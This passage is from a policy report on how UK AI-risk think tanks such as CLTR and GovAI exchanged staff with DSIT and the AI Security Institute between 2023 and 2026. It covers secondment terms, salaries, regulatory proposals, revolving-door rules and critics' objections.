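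Policy and strategy staff earn much less, as two 2026 adverts from the AI Security Institute show. The *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* advert offered £44,620 to £52,090, plus a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent of salary, for running research projects, drafting policy reports and briefing officials. It gave no contract length and did not ask for a particular career background. Candidates needed security clearance and went through three interviews, one testing standard civil service behaviours. The *Strategy Lead* advert offered £54,415 and required a deep understanding of how Whitehall works, which favours people who are already officials.

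At these salaries DSIT could have appointed a policy analyst by exception without asking the Commission, so Class Approvals matter mainly for technical staff. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, but non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. Some foreign researchers at British think tanks would therefore be eligible for a technical job at AISI but not a policy job.

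### Eight days or forty

An invented case illustrates the practical difference between the routes. An analyst at a think tank advises DSIT in the eight working weeks before the Bletchley summit, from Monday 4 September to Friday 27 October 2023. She either goes on secondment for one day a week or leaves the think tank for a full-time fixed-term post.

The comparison uses the 2026 Strategy Lead salary of £54,415 because the 2023 terms are not public. The advert listed an employer pension contribution of £15,764, so a full year costs £70,179, or about £270 per day over 260 working days. This estimate excludes National Insurance and office costs, and assumes that DSIT refunds pension contributions as well as salary.

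| | Secondment, one day a week | Fixed-term post, full time |
|---|---|---|
| Days worked | 8 | 40 |
| Employer | The think tank | DSIT |
| Cost to DSIT | Up to about £2,160, or nothing if the think tank asks for no refund | About £10,800 |
| Selection | Agreement between the two organisations; no competition required | Open competition, or direct appointment by exception |
| Maximum length without the Commission's approval | Two years | Two years, if by exception |
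| Conduct rules | Civil Service Code | Civil Service Code |
| Main interest to disclose | A current employer that works on the same policy | A former employer |

A higher think tank salary would change the first column. If the think tank pays the analyst £65,000, her eight days cost it £2,000 in salary. DSIT could refund at most £1,674, the salary for those days at the civil service rate, so the think tank would have to cover at least £326. These sums are small for either organisation. The number of days matters more to DSIT, because an adviser with eight days can comment on drafts and attend meetings, while someone with forty could be responsible for a piece of work from start to finish.

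The secondee also has more to disclose. She works the other four days of the week for an organisation that may be writing to the same department about the same policy, so the question of what to disclose comes up again whenever her employer publishes something or meets officials. The fixed-term appointee has left that job, so she would declare it once, along with any remaining tie, such as an unpaid affiliation or an agreement to return.

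The Recruitment Principles require panel members to declare conflicts of interest. They contain no equivalent procedure for appointees, beyond requiring that they can comply with the Civil Service Code. Any more detailed duty to declare would come from departmental rules or the secondment agreement, and the agreements with CLTR and GovAI are not public.

### What the official counts show

Two freedom of information releases partly show who joined DSIT by exception in the summer of 2024. DSIT's *Response* (2024) of 30 August gives 13 such appointments in July and three in August. DSIT's *Response* (2024) of 12 September lists the appointments between 4 July and 19 August by general job title and grade. It gives the total as 14, but its table has 15 rows. The grades in the table match those in the 30 August release except that one Grade 7 official is missing. That official could have joined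 after 19 August, so 15 is probably right.

Five of the 15 were technical staff at AISI. Only one of the 15 was marked as a secondee, a Grade 7 policy manager working on AI. DSIT withheld the person's name and did not give their home organisation, which could have been a think tank, a university or a company. The appointment came after the period covered by GovAI's report and well after Whittlestone's secondment began, so it confirms neither case. It also can't be added to the register as a new case, because the home organisation is unknown.

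DSIT called this number of exceptions typical and said its work meant "significant numbers of secondees and fixed term technical hires". Sixteen appointments in about eight weeks would come to roughly 100 a year. The true annual figure may be higher, because the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* reports fewer exceptions than usual across government in July and August 2024. Neither release gives the total number of secondees in DSIT or AISI.

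Senior secondments are easier to trace because the Civil Service Commission does not publish names below Pay Band 2. Its *October 2025 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists the names and job titles of two people who went to DSIT that month on secondments of six and eight months. CLTR and GovAI did not give their secondees' grades, so the absence of a public notice for them could simply mean that they were below Pay Band 2.

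### The route in each case

The table classifies the people in the case register by route.

| Case | Route | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Jess Whittlestone | Secondment, one day a week; CLTR remained her employer | End date, and whether DSIT refunded her salary |
| At least two people from GovAI | Secondment | Length, hours, host teams and who paid |
| GovAI researcher in DSIT's register of interests | Secondment, since ended | Dates, and whether this person is one of the two above |
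| Former GovAI fellows at AISI | Unknown; full-time jobs | Whether permanent or fixed-term, and whether they won an open competition |
| Ben Clifford | Unknown | Whether he had a government contract at all |
| Jade Leung | Unknown | Contract type in her AISI and Downing Street posts, and the terms of her current roles |
| Henry de Zoete | Unknown | Contract type, and how the government selected him as director |

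Leung publicly praised Class Approvals for helping AISI compete for specialists, but she was speaking as one of AISI's leaders, and her praise does not show that she joined through them. Her current roles may be on different terms from her earlier ones, since she gave up both full-time posts in September 2026. If AISI's director ranks as a director in the civil service, a commissioner would normally chair an open competition for a post at De Zoete's level. The government has announced neither a competition nor an exception for him.

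## Which skills and contacts did they bring, and how did officials value them?

Ministers and the leaders of the Taskforce and AISI have often praised the outside technical experts they hired. No known published official statement singles out think tank staff in the same way. The nearest thing to an official invitation came from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was the Prime Minister's representative in preparing the Bletchley summit.

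### Two descriptions of the shortage

In June 2023, Ian Hogarth found only one frontier AI researcher at DSIT, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD to join in April. Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, had recruited him herself. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, Hogarth credited Rajkumar with influencing much of the government's investment in AI safety and wrote that the department needed more people like him. He also cited former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who had said that May that no one in government could get AI right.

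Rajkumar worked in policy. A year later, in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth gave Rajkumar's title as the Technology Secretary's AI policy adviser. Hogarth's figure therefore measures how few people in DSIT had worked on the technology themselves, and is weak evidence about the supply of policy staff.

Clifford described a different gap, a lack of knowledge on both sides. In June 2023 he told the Effective Altruism Global conference in London that people who cared about AI safety should look for chances to "join or be seconded into government". He thought most people in policy did not know the arguments about risk that his listeners knew well, and he warned the audience that apocalyptic claims rarely work on policymakers.

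Hogarth wanted people who could test models, which few think tank analysts could do. Clifford's invitation covered people who could explain why the models might be dangerous, which was much of what CLTR and GovAI did. But it was a conference remark, not a recruitment scheme. CLTR was arranging Jess Whittlestone's secondment by August, but no public evidence connects it to Clifford's remark.

### What officials praised

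By the end of October 2023, Hogarth considered hiring the hardest part of his job. Pay for machine learning researchers had risen steeply, and the leading companies also offered prestige and a chance to learn. He wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report that the team could compete on mission but not on money. He put the team's collective experience at 150 years, three times what it had been seven weeks earlier.

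In the same report he welcomed Jade Leung and praised her for expertise close to the think tanks' own. He called her a leading expert in the governance of frontier AI, listed regulation and international governance among her subjects, and recommended her doctoral thesis. But he introduced her by her job at OpenAI and didn't mention that she had helped found GovAI.

In September 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, praised Leung's "immense knowledge and skill" and credited her with building up AISI, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and setting up AI Growth Zones, according to the Cabinet Office. Ministers nearly always praise departing advisers, so his praise is weak evidence of how ministers valued her while she was in the job.

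Parliament's judgement carries more weight, because MPs had not hired the people they were judging. According to Research Professional News, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called AISI's team "impressive and growing" in May 2024. The committee praised the researchers and technical experts, and wanted the next government to keep letting the Institute recruit the staff it needed. In November 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), an outside commentary, similarly credited AISI with bringing top technical talent into government on lower pay than the private sector offers.

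### How many staff AISI recruited and kept

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and reported having more than 100 technical staff in 2026. It has not published comparable figures for policy staff or a retention rate for either group.

The two totals count people in post, so they cannot show how many left in between. Some turnover is to be expected, because all 15 senior AISI appointees on the Civil Service Commission's list for mid-2025 had 24-month contracts. The only other evidence concerns the four research leaders Hogarth named in May 2024: Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield, Yarin Gal and Leung. At least three of them still held senior posts at the Institute two years later, though Leung has since given up her full-time role. Their cases are weak evidence about turnover among other staff, and no evidence about analysts from think tanks.

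### Knowledge of risk and of model evaluation

Whittlestone's publications are the best evidence that a think tank secondee had this knowledge. GovAI's list of them includes *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), which she wrote with researchers from AI companies and other bodies. The paper recommends that testers ask separately whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping with a cyber attack, and whether it would tend to do so. AISI later took up both questions.

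Her role at DSIT concerned regulation, so she probably used her knowledge of evaluation to judge policy options. No published DSIT document records how she used it.

The civil service wanted this kind of knowledge. Peter Wallich, the former AISI adviser, told GovInsider that a frontier AI training course he developed with a colleague had reached over 400 civil servants, and that demand was high. He did not describe his career before AISI in the interview, so the course is evidence of demand, but not evidence that he brought the knowledge from a think tank.

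### Policy drafting: the July 2023 paper

Members of GovAI and CLTR had written detailed regulatory proposals before either organisation is known to have seconded anyone to DSIT for frontier AI policy. The most important was *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*, published in July 2023. Many people co-wrote it, including Whittlestone, Leung (then still at OpenAI), academics, and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

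The paper defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It gave three reasons they are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and the abilities can spread widely, for instance when someone copies or reproduces the model.

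The authors then proposed three building blocks for regulation:

- a process for setting safety standards for developers;
- registration and reporting duties, so that regulators can see what developers are building;
- ways of making developers comply with the standards.

They saw company self-regulation as a first step and expected that governments would have to go further. For the third block, they discussed giving a supervisory authority enforcement powers, or requiring a licence to develop or release the most powerful models. They also suggested an initial set of standards, under which a developer would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and keep watching for new dangers afterwards.

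CLTR said in an update that August that it had presented the paper to No. 10, and that the Prime Minister's special advisers on AI attended with "the director and deputy director" of DSIT. A department has many directors, so these were presumably the two officials responsible for AI policy. The account shows that a small think tank could get senior people to hear a regulatory proposal, but it comes from CLTR itself, and neither No. 10 nor DSIT is known to have published its own account.

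### What the government adopted

The vocabulary moved into government first. The Taskforce put "frontier" into its name in September, and the government chose frontier AI as the subject of its summit. The paper may have contributed, but the phrase was also spreading in industry. Four AI companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same month the paper came out.

The government adopted the idea of testing models before release but did not make it compulsory. Clifford told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) that, in November 2023, nine leading developers of language models had agreed to work with the governments of the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. He said the state was involved because companies do not know enough about the most serious cyber and biological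 threats to test for them, and because competition would push them to release sooner. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, but it had no serious rival with a similar product at the time.

External examination before release was also one of the standards the paper suggested. But the agreement was voluntary, and the paper had argued that voluntary measures would not be enough.

The other two building blocks, legal reporting duties and enforcement, did not follow:

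- In December 2023 Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that she expected no AI bill in that session of Parliament.
- In March 2025 Feryal Clark, a minister in the new Labour government, was asked about giving AISI regulatory powers. She replied that the government had an ambition to legislate for the most powerful systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
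- That October, Baroness Lloyd answered a question about binding functions for the Institute by describing its commitment to scientific research into the most serious risks (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).
- In April 2026 Narayan, asked about compulsory independent safety assessments, said that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. AISI's role was to build the evidence (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

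Another ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, promised legislation "where needed", and only if there was evidence of serious gaps. So between 2023 and 2026 ministers moved towards a law and then away from it, while the think tanks' proposals changed little.

The voluntary arrangement came under strain in autumn 2026. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* covered reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. AISI had already published a letter in September saying that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October Narayan confirmed that the Institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This access still rested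 on voluntary agreements, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. The 2023 paper had called for governments to have roughly this kind of power.

According to 10 Downing Street, by the end of November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham was calling for developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and for independent experts to check how they manage those risks. The 2023 paper also includes reporting and outside scrutiny. But Burnham was asking for international agreement, and AISI's briefings were the immediate prompt, so the similarity is weak evidence of where his ideas came from.

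In a second proposal, aimed directly at Whitehall, the think tank analyst Whittlestone and a co-author suggested that leading AI companies share information with the Office for AI so that officials could prepare policy in advance. GovAI lists the post under Whittlestone's name. Companies later gave government a closer view of their models, but through AISI and its tests. The proposal clearly shows drafting skill, but nobody has documented a passage in a government paper that a think tank secondee wrote.

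### Contacts in AI companies and research groups

CLTR and GovAI staff wrote the July paper with employees of three large AI companies, which shows that they had contacts there. Critics later argued that such contacts narrowed the government's policy.

No documented instance exists of a think tank secondee using such contacts on the government's behalf. Early access to their models was the most valuable thing companies could offer the Taskforce, and several had promised it in June 2023, before Whittlestone's secondment began. After a visit to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth did thank people who had told AI researchers to join the Taskforce or had used their goodwill with company leaders to promote its work (Frontier AI Taskforce). He described some of them as AI researchers but named no one.

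The Taskforce's formal partnerships fit the same pattern. By the end of October 2023 it had 11 partner organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and the American think tank RAND. CLTR and GovAI were not partners. In September, Hogarth had named two secondees, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops new ways of governing technology. They were to help design tests of AI's effects on society.

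### Contacts in Whitehall

The record on contacts is better, and they came before the job. In August 2023, while CLTR was still arranging Whittlestone's secondment, she was already advising several DSIT policy teams informally, and the presentation at No. 10 had taken place. CLTR's founders had been civil servants, which may have made both easier. A secondment made such a relationship formal.

Clifford's remark about a gap "on both sides" suggests that think tanks also benefit, since secondees can bring back knowledge of how departments make decisions. No secondee from CLTR or GovAI has published an account of what they learned, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

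### A shared training route

By 2026 AISI and CLTR were both supplying projects to the "applied track" that GovAI had added to its three-month fellowship. The track is for people who want to work on AI governance in non-research jobs. GovAI and partner organisations propose the projects, according to *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* (2026), GovAI's advert for the next intake. Besides AISI and CLTR, the partners in summer 2026 included the technical non-profit Far.AI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

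GovAI fellows have written policy memos for decisions being made at the time, designed a training programme for policymakers, managed policy engagement and built internal software. GovAI did not specify which of these projects came from AISI. Fellows also attend seminars and question sessions with experts, and GovAI encourages them to discuss their next job with its staff and network.

GovAI pays the fellows, who work from its London office, so being on an AISI project does not make them civil servants. AISI can still see their work before they apply for a post, and they gain a contact inside the Institute. This is a closer link than is known to have existed under the 2023 fellowship, some of whose fellows later took jobs at AISI.

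The winter fellowship pays £12,000 for three months, equivalent to £48,000 a year, which is within the range AISI offered a strategy and delivery adviser in 2026.

### What transferred badly

Security clearance is the best-documented obstacle. Wallich told GovInsider that long and restrictive vetting can stop experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. This matters particularly for GovAI, which recruits internationally and sponsors short-term visas for its fellows. Slow clearance is also a bigger problem for secondees than for permanent officials, because someone seconded for one day a week over six months could lose much of that time waiting.

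Wallich also criticised standard recruitment panels, which undervalue a candidate's specialist knowledge. For the strategy and delivery post, AISI tested three general civil service behaviours: communicating and influencing, making effective decisions, and delivering at pace. GovAI selects its fellows with a short test of abstract reasoning, a paid work test, an interview and references. Doing well in one process does not guarantee success in the other. Wallich added that rigid promotion structures frustrate people once they are in government.

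There is less evidence about the pace of the work. Hogarth wrote in 2024 of the "difficulties and bureaucracy" that his team had overcome, without describing them. The work was fast, and AISI warned applicants for the strategy post that new models appear every few weeks and that the job would not suit people who need to be the expert in the room before they act. Analysts used to spending months on a paper could find this an adjustment, but no former think tank analyst has publicly complained about the pace.

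Limits on publishing are the least certain obstacle. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists opportunities to publish among the benefits of working there, and CLTR kept publishing on AI regulation after Whittlestone's secondment began. But confidential testing restricts what staff can say. In AISI's May 2024 report, Hogarth released headline results for models already available to the public. He also confirmed that AISI had tested one model before its release and promised to share more about such tests later. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he couldn't go into great detail about the access agreements with companies. A secondee who worked on regulation might never have seen confidential material of this kind.

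### What AISI's adverts ask for

Think tank analysts are used to both doing research and writing for policymakers, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) tends to put these into separate jobs. AISI advertised for a *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* in the team that studies how AI can influence what people believe and do. Besides writing and briefing, the adviser would obtain ethical and legal approvals, recruit engineers and arrange contracts. Applicants had to follow academic research closely enough to coordinate it "without being a researcher yourself". AISI discouraged applications from people who wanted to do research themselves or to work only on strategy.

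The one essential requirement was a wish to reduce the risks of frontier AI, which many think tank staff would easily meet. They would find it harder to show the knowledge of Whitehall required for the Strategy Lead post, though a secondment could give them some of it.

A research advert from the AI Security Institute was closer to what GovAI's researchers do. The post involved building detailed models of how someone might misuse AI, reasoning about uncertain scenarios and explaining the findings to policymakers. But applicants had to draw on cybersecurity and machine learning literature, and some projects could involve practical work in those fields. An analyst trained in law or political science could do the reasoning and writing but might struggle with the technical parts.

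At least seven of the eight openings on the AI Security Institute (AISI) jobs page in October 2026 were in engineering, technical work or research leadership. AISI advertised its strategy and delivery post separately, so the page understates its demand for strategy and delivery staff. GovAI told applicants to its applied track that the field most needs operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who can engage with policymakers. Except for communications, these needs closely match AISI's strategy and delivery post.

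## Who moved from government into the think tanks?

Since the start of 2023, at least three officials have left government for CLTR or GovAI: Tommy Shaffer Shane, John Lidiard and Sophie Williams. Oliver Ritchie, who came from HM Treasury, may be a fourth. Only one publicly named analyst, Jess Whittlestone, moved directly the other way, though GovAI also sent people to government whom it did not name.

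Most of the evidence is short biographies that the new employers published, which rarely give dates. But DSIT was created in February 2023 and AISI that November, so nobody can have left either of them earlier.

### From DSIT to CLTR

Shaffer Shane's move is the clearest case. At DSIT he led a team with a £10 million programme to develop AI techniques for analysing disinformation that affected national security, according to CNAS's *Tommy Shaffer Shane*. He also assessed the "epistemic risks" of frontier AI, meaning threats to people's ability to work out what is true, and developed policy responses to them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Tommy Shaffer Shane* confirms the £10 million project, but only the CNAS profile mentions the frontier AI work.

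Before government he was head of policy at First Draft, a non-profit that worked against disinformation. He had joined CLTR by May 2024, since the think tank published his paper on AI and disinformation that spring. He therefore moved in the 15 months after DSIT was created.

CLTR had a history of employing former officials. Both its founders had worked at the Department for International Development, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

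Hamish Hobbs, now CLTR's Director of AI Policy, is an indirect case. According to Longview's *Hamish Hobbs*, he had advised the Office for AI and the Prime Minister of Australia. He later worked at Longview, which placed him in the OECD's foresight unit, and before joining Longview he had been a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Longview does not date his British government job. If only the last known employer is counted, as with Jade Leung's move into AISI, he would be a hire from a charity.

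### Officials who joined GovAI

John Lidiard was a senior policy adviser on digital technology and supported the delivery of AISI's misuse evaluations. "Supported the delivery" could mean work such as planning or commissioning, so it does not show that he ran tests himself. GovAI's page *John Lidiard* describes him as a research scholar working on British AI policy. He was on GovAI's staff in mid-2026, but its *Team* page did not list him that November.

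Williams advised ministers at the Home Office and DSIT before she became a researcher on AI policy and regulation at GovAI. She had also worked for the Financial Conduct Authority and for a forum where British regulators coordinate on digital issues. GovAI did not give the order of these jobs, so she may not have moved there directly from DSIT.

At the Treasury, Ritchie advised ministers on tax reform, international negotiations, corruption, decarbonisation and the response to COVID-19, according to GovAI's *Oliver Ritchie*. He also led the team that briefed the Chancellor on the pandemic. His government work was not about AI, but he later worked on British AI policy at GovAI and at IAPS, another research organisation. He is now UK policy lead at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. None of these organisations has published the date he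 left the Treasury, so he may have left before 2023.

Markus Anderljung, now a principal researcher at GovAI, worked at the Cabinet Office on secondment in 2022, so he does not count as a recruit from government.

### Moves to neighbouring organisations

Peter Wallich left AISI for the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit. He told GovInsider that he manages the relaunch of the Astra Fellowship there, which trains AI safety researchers and is meant to help employers find them. The Institute supports research and does not mainly produce policy, so his move does not count as one to a think tank.

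Brigit Goebelbecker made a similar move, from AISI to CAIF. She spent two years as AISI's strategy principal, working with its executives on priorities and organisation. In September 2026 CAIF announced that she would become its first chief executive in October. CAIF funds and conducts research on cooperation between AI systems and people. It is not a policy think tank, though its research director is also a GovAI affiliate.

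UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create AISI, left the civil service in August 2024. He next appears as an AI researcher at Cambridge University. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, he co-wrote a report on the expected AI bill with academics and the Tony Blair Institute, which recommended keeping AISI independent and leaving regulation to each sector's authorities. He had paused a PhD to join the government, so his departure was more like a return to academia than a move to a think tank.

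### Henry de Zoete's route out and back

De Zoete is the only person known to have left a senior AI post in government, worked on AI governance at an outside body and then returned to run a government AI organisation. He first worked in government as a special adviser (a political appointee who helps a minister) at the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013. He was later digital director of the Vote Leave campaign, and sat on the Cabinet Office's board from 2020 to 2024. As the Prime Minister's AI adviser from 2023, he was one of Britain's two lead negotiators for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, according to the Oxford Martin School.

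He left Downing Street in July 2024 and became a senior adviser and visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In March 2026 he returned to government as DSIT's part-time adviser on AI and investment (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). His job was to attract investors, represent Britain at international meetings and contribute to AI policy. He became AISI's director that August.

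De Zoete therefore joined AISI from DSIT, about 20 months after he had left Downing Street. He said in March that he would keep his Oxford fellowship, so for some months he worked for both the department and a university programme on AI governance. Whittlestone's secondment involved a similar overlap. When Trendall asked about de Zoete's hours, salary and grade, and whether the job had been advertised, DSIT replied only that the appointment had followed the recruitment rules.

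### Comparing the two directions

| Person | Government work | Next organisation | Type of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tommy Shaffer Shane | DSIT | CLTR | Direct |
| John Lidiard | Digital policy; AISI's misuse evaluations | GovAI | Direct, as far as is known |
| Sophie Williams | Home Office and DSIT | GovAI | Probably direct |
| Oliver Ritchie | HM Treasury | GovAI | Probably direct; may predate 2023 |
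| Hamish Hobbs | Office for AI | CLTR, after Longview | Indirect |
| Markus Anderljung | Cabinet Office, on secondment | GovAI | Return to his employer, before 2023 |
| Henry de Zoete | Downing Street | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Borderline; later returned |
| Peter Wallich | AISI | Constellation Institute | To a neighbouring non-profit |
| Brigit Goebelbecker | AISI | CAIF | To a neighbouring non-profit |
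| Nitarshan Rajkumar | DSIT and AISI | Cambridge University | To a university |

On the strictest count, three people moved from government to an AI risk think tank, or four if Ritchie is included. The lowest count in the other direction is also three or four, most of them unnamed. These numbers are too small and uncertain to show which move was more common.

Moves out of government are also easier to find in the sources than moves into it, because think tanks have good reason to advertise that a researcher used to advise ministers, while departments seldom name junior staff. If even five or six of GovAI's former fellows joined AISI, more people would have moved from think tanks into government than the other way.

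The moves in the two directions differ more clearly in their terms than in their number. Shaffer Shane, Lidiard and Williams took staff jobs at the think tanks, whereas Whittlestone worked one day a week for DSIT. The same number of people also matters more to a small employer such as GovAI, which listed 60 staff in November 2026, far fewer than DSIT employed.

### What former officials know

When British officials want a minister to decide something, they write a submission, a short paper that sets out the issue, the options and a recommendation. Lawyers, finance staff, other teams and a senior official usually have to clear it first. The minister's private office then controls when the minister sees it and passes back the reply. Williams and Ritchie both advised ministers, so they would have learned which team handles a question, who can block an answer and how little a minister will read.

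A think tank can use this knowledge to propose something a particular team could do next month. For example, Shaffer Shane argued in *AI incident reporting* (CLTR, 2024) that DSIT had no central, up-to-date picture of AI failures and misuse, even though news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 incidents since 2014. Aviation and medicine already have systems for collecting and investigating incidents.

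He asked the department for three things:

- a system for government to report incidents in its own use of AI, perhaps by extending the standard that public bodies already use to publish details of their algorithms;
- a review, with regulators and experts, of where the gaps were most worrying;
- staff in DSIT to monitor and investigate incidents, possibly starting with a trial database.

None of these obviously needed a new law, and he named the teams that could use the reports, AISI and the department's Central AI Risk Function. A former official might be expected to write this way, though an outsider could also have named the teams because DSIT's structure was public. Shaffer Shane was also writing a PhD on AI incidents, which is a likelier source for the subject than his old job.

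His disinformation paper overlaps more closely with his government work, as it covers how AI would affect the threat he had spent his time at DSIT analysing. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience said the paper made ten findings and three recommendations to the government.

At GovAI, Ritchie and Anderljung, who had both worked in central government, wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow* with Tom Rachman. This history of British AI regulation describes the UK as less cautious than the EU but more willing to address risks than the United States. A scholar without government experience could have written a similar account. GovAI's page for Lidiard listed no publications.

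### The Business Appointment Rules

The government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* apply to civil servants who take outside jobs, including permanent staff, people on fixed-term contracts and special advisers. The rules aim to prevent officials from favouring an organisation that might hire them, former officials from exploiting their contacts or sensitive information, and employers from gaining an unfair advantage by hiring them.

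| Grade on leaving | Period covered | When an application is needed | Who decides | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 6 and below | One year, exceptionally two | If the job meets one of seven tests | The department | Usually nothing |
| Deputy director and director | Two years | If the job meets one of seven tests | The department | A summary from the department |
| Director general and permanent secretary | Two years | For every new role | Usually the Prime Minister, on the Civil Service Commission's advice | The Commission's advice |

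Permanent secretaries, who run departments, normally wait at least three months before starting an outside job. Officials at other grades have no standard waiting period, but the decision-maker can impose one. Any restriction must end within two years of the person's last day of paid service.

Permanent secretaries and directors general normally face a two-year ban on lobbying the government for their new employer. Departments can impose a similar ban on more junior staff. Lobbying here means contacting ministers or officials to influence a decision, a policy or the award of money. Under the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* guidance, a former official with a ban can still publish research, answer a formal consultation or accept an invitation to a meeting. Asking for the meeting, or promoting the employer's position unprompted, would count as lobbying.

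The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments used to advise on the most senior cases. Its former chair, Eric Pickles, told MPs in June 2025 that it was "dead in the water, next to useless" (Markson, 2025, *Revolving-doors shakeup*). The committee closed on 13 October 2025. The Civil Service Commission took over senior officials' cases, and the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards took over those of former ministers. Stuart (2025), who heads the Commission, writes in *Advising on exits* that departments still handle the vast majority of applications.

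In 2026 the Civil Service Commission began to audit how departments treat junior leavers and to review the Rules themselves (*Advising on exits*, 2026). Its consultation asked which sanctions or contractual duties would make people comply (Markson, *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules*, 2026). This suggests that the Commission doubts whether the present Rules are easy to enforce. It planned to finish the review in autumn 2026 but has not announced a result.

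### Would the Rules catch a mid-level analyst?

If a Grade 7 policy analyst, a few ranks below deputy director, left DSIT's AI policy directorate for a paid job at CLTR, the Rules would normally apply to her for a year. She would need permission only if she met one of the seven tests.

She probably would. One test is whether she had any official dealings with the new employer in her last two years in government, and CLTR regularly briefs DSIT's AI teams. Another is whether the job involves making representations to government, and most of CLTR's work in 2024 was workshops, briefings and reports for government. A job without government contact, such as research, at an organisation she had never dealt with might meet none of the tests.

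A DSIT official taking a paid policy job at a non-profit think tank would have to complete the full application form, because the shorter one covers only unpaid roles, charity trusteeships and academic research. DSIT would probably approve the move, perhaps with a temporary ban on lobbying. Under such a ban, she could publish a paper urging DSIT to change its policy, but could not ask her former colleagues for a meeting about it.

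Outsiders would be unlikely to learn of any of this, because departments publish decisions only for deputy directors and above. A former policy adviser may therefore have applied even if no decision was published.

It is less clear whether the Rules cover secondees such as Whittlestone. The Rules expressly include civil servants whom a department lends to other organisations, but do not mention people who come in on loan and then go back. An analyst who returns to her think tank might be covered as a temporary civil servant. If she is, the guidance counts a return to a former profession in her favour.

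## What did critics object to, and what replies did they get?

Most critics of the government's AI recruitment worried about AI companies and a small circle of wealthy donors. On the public record, only Luke Kemp, a research affiliate at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected specifically to AI risk think tanks lending staff to government. Others objected to advisers' financial interests, the lack of civil society voices, and the government's shift in focus to extreme risks during 2023. Officials answered some of these points and ignored others.

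### Independence

Kemp told a journalist in September 2023 that he saw a definite push to place people from existential risk organisations directly into policymaking, and that he had expressed reservations about it. CLTR was arranging Jess Whittlestone's secondment to DSIT at the time. Kemp argued that people in his field could not be trusted as fair regulators or scholars if they had deep connections to "the bodies we're trying to regulate".

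Kemp could have meant two things by this. One is that an analyst who works for DSIT one day a week may become reluctant to criticise it the rest of the week. The other is that a think tank with friends and funders in the AI industry may bring the industry's outlook into the department that is supposed to restrain it.

In her published reply, Whittlestone said she shared the concern about companies dominating discussions of regulation. She said she had argued for more independent experts at the Bletchley summit to reduce the risk of regulatory capture, in which public bodies come to serve the groups they are meant to oversee. She also wanted policy to draw on diverse perspectives. On this view, a secondee from a non-profit helps counterbalance the companies' influence. She did not address whether a secondee can still criticise the host department.

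CLTR's later publications are some evidence on that, though outsiders cannot know what it decided not to publish. Its response on AI regulation and its paper on AI incidents, both from 2024, show that it kept publishing criticism. The criticism was constructive and came with practical proposals, but one would expect that from an organisation that needs access to officials, whether or not it lends them staff.

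The think tanks did have ties to industry, particularly GovAI. In 2023 its founder, Allan Dafoe, chaired its advisory board while leading work on long-term AI strategy and governance at DeepMind. GovAI acknowledged on its website that such dual roles "warrant careful attention to conflicts of interest". CLTR's main funder at the time drew on money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and one of its former directors. Andrea Miotti, then head of strategy at the AI safety company Conjecture, thought that close ties had made the AI branch of effective altruism subservient to AI companies, and called this regulatory capture.

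Michael Levine, a spokesperson for the donor Open Philanthropy, disagreed. He said that people inspired by effective altruism had warned about AI before today's leading companies existed, and that many of the organisations Open Philanthropy funded supported strong regulation despite the industry's objections.

The July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation supports both sides. Its contributors from CLTR and GovAI wanted reporting duties and enforcement, which would bind the largest developers most. But employees of those developers were co-authors, and the paper discussed licences, which an established company can obtain more easily than a new one. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Parliament against rules that would create a "government-protected cartel" based on speculative risks, though as an investor it had its own interest in light regulation. This dispute concerns what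 the think tanks proposed and provides no evidence of how any secondee behaved inside DSIT.

### Conflicts of interest

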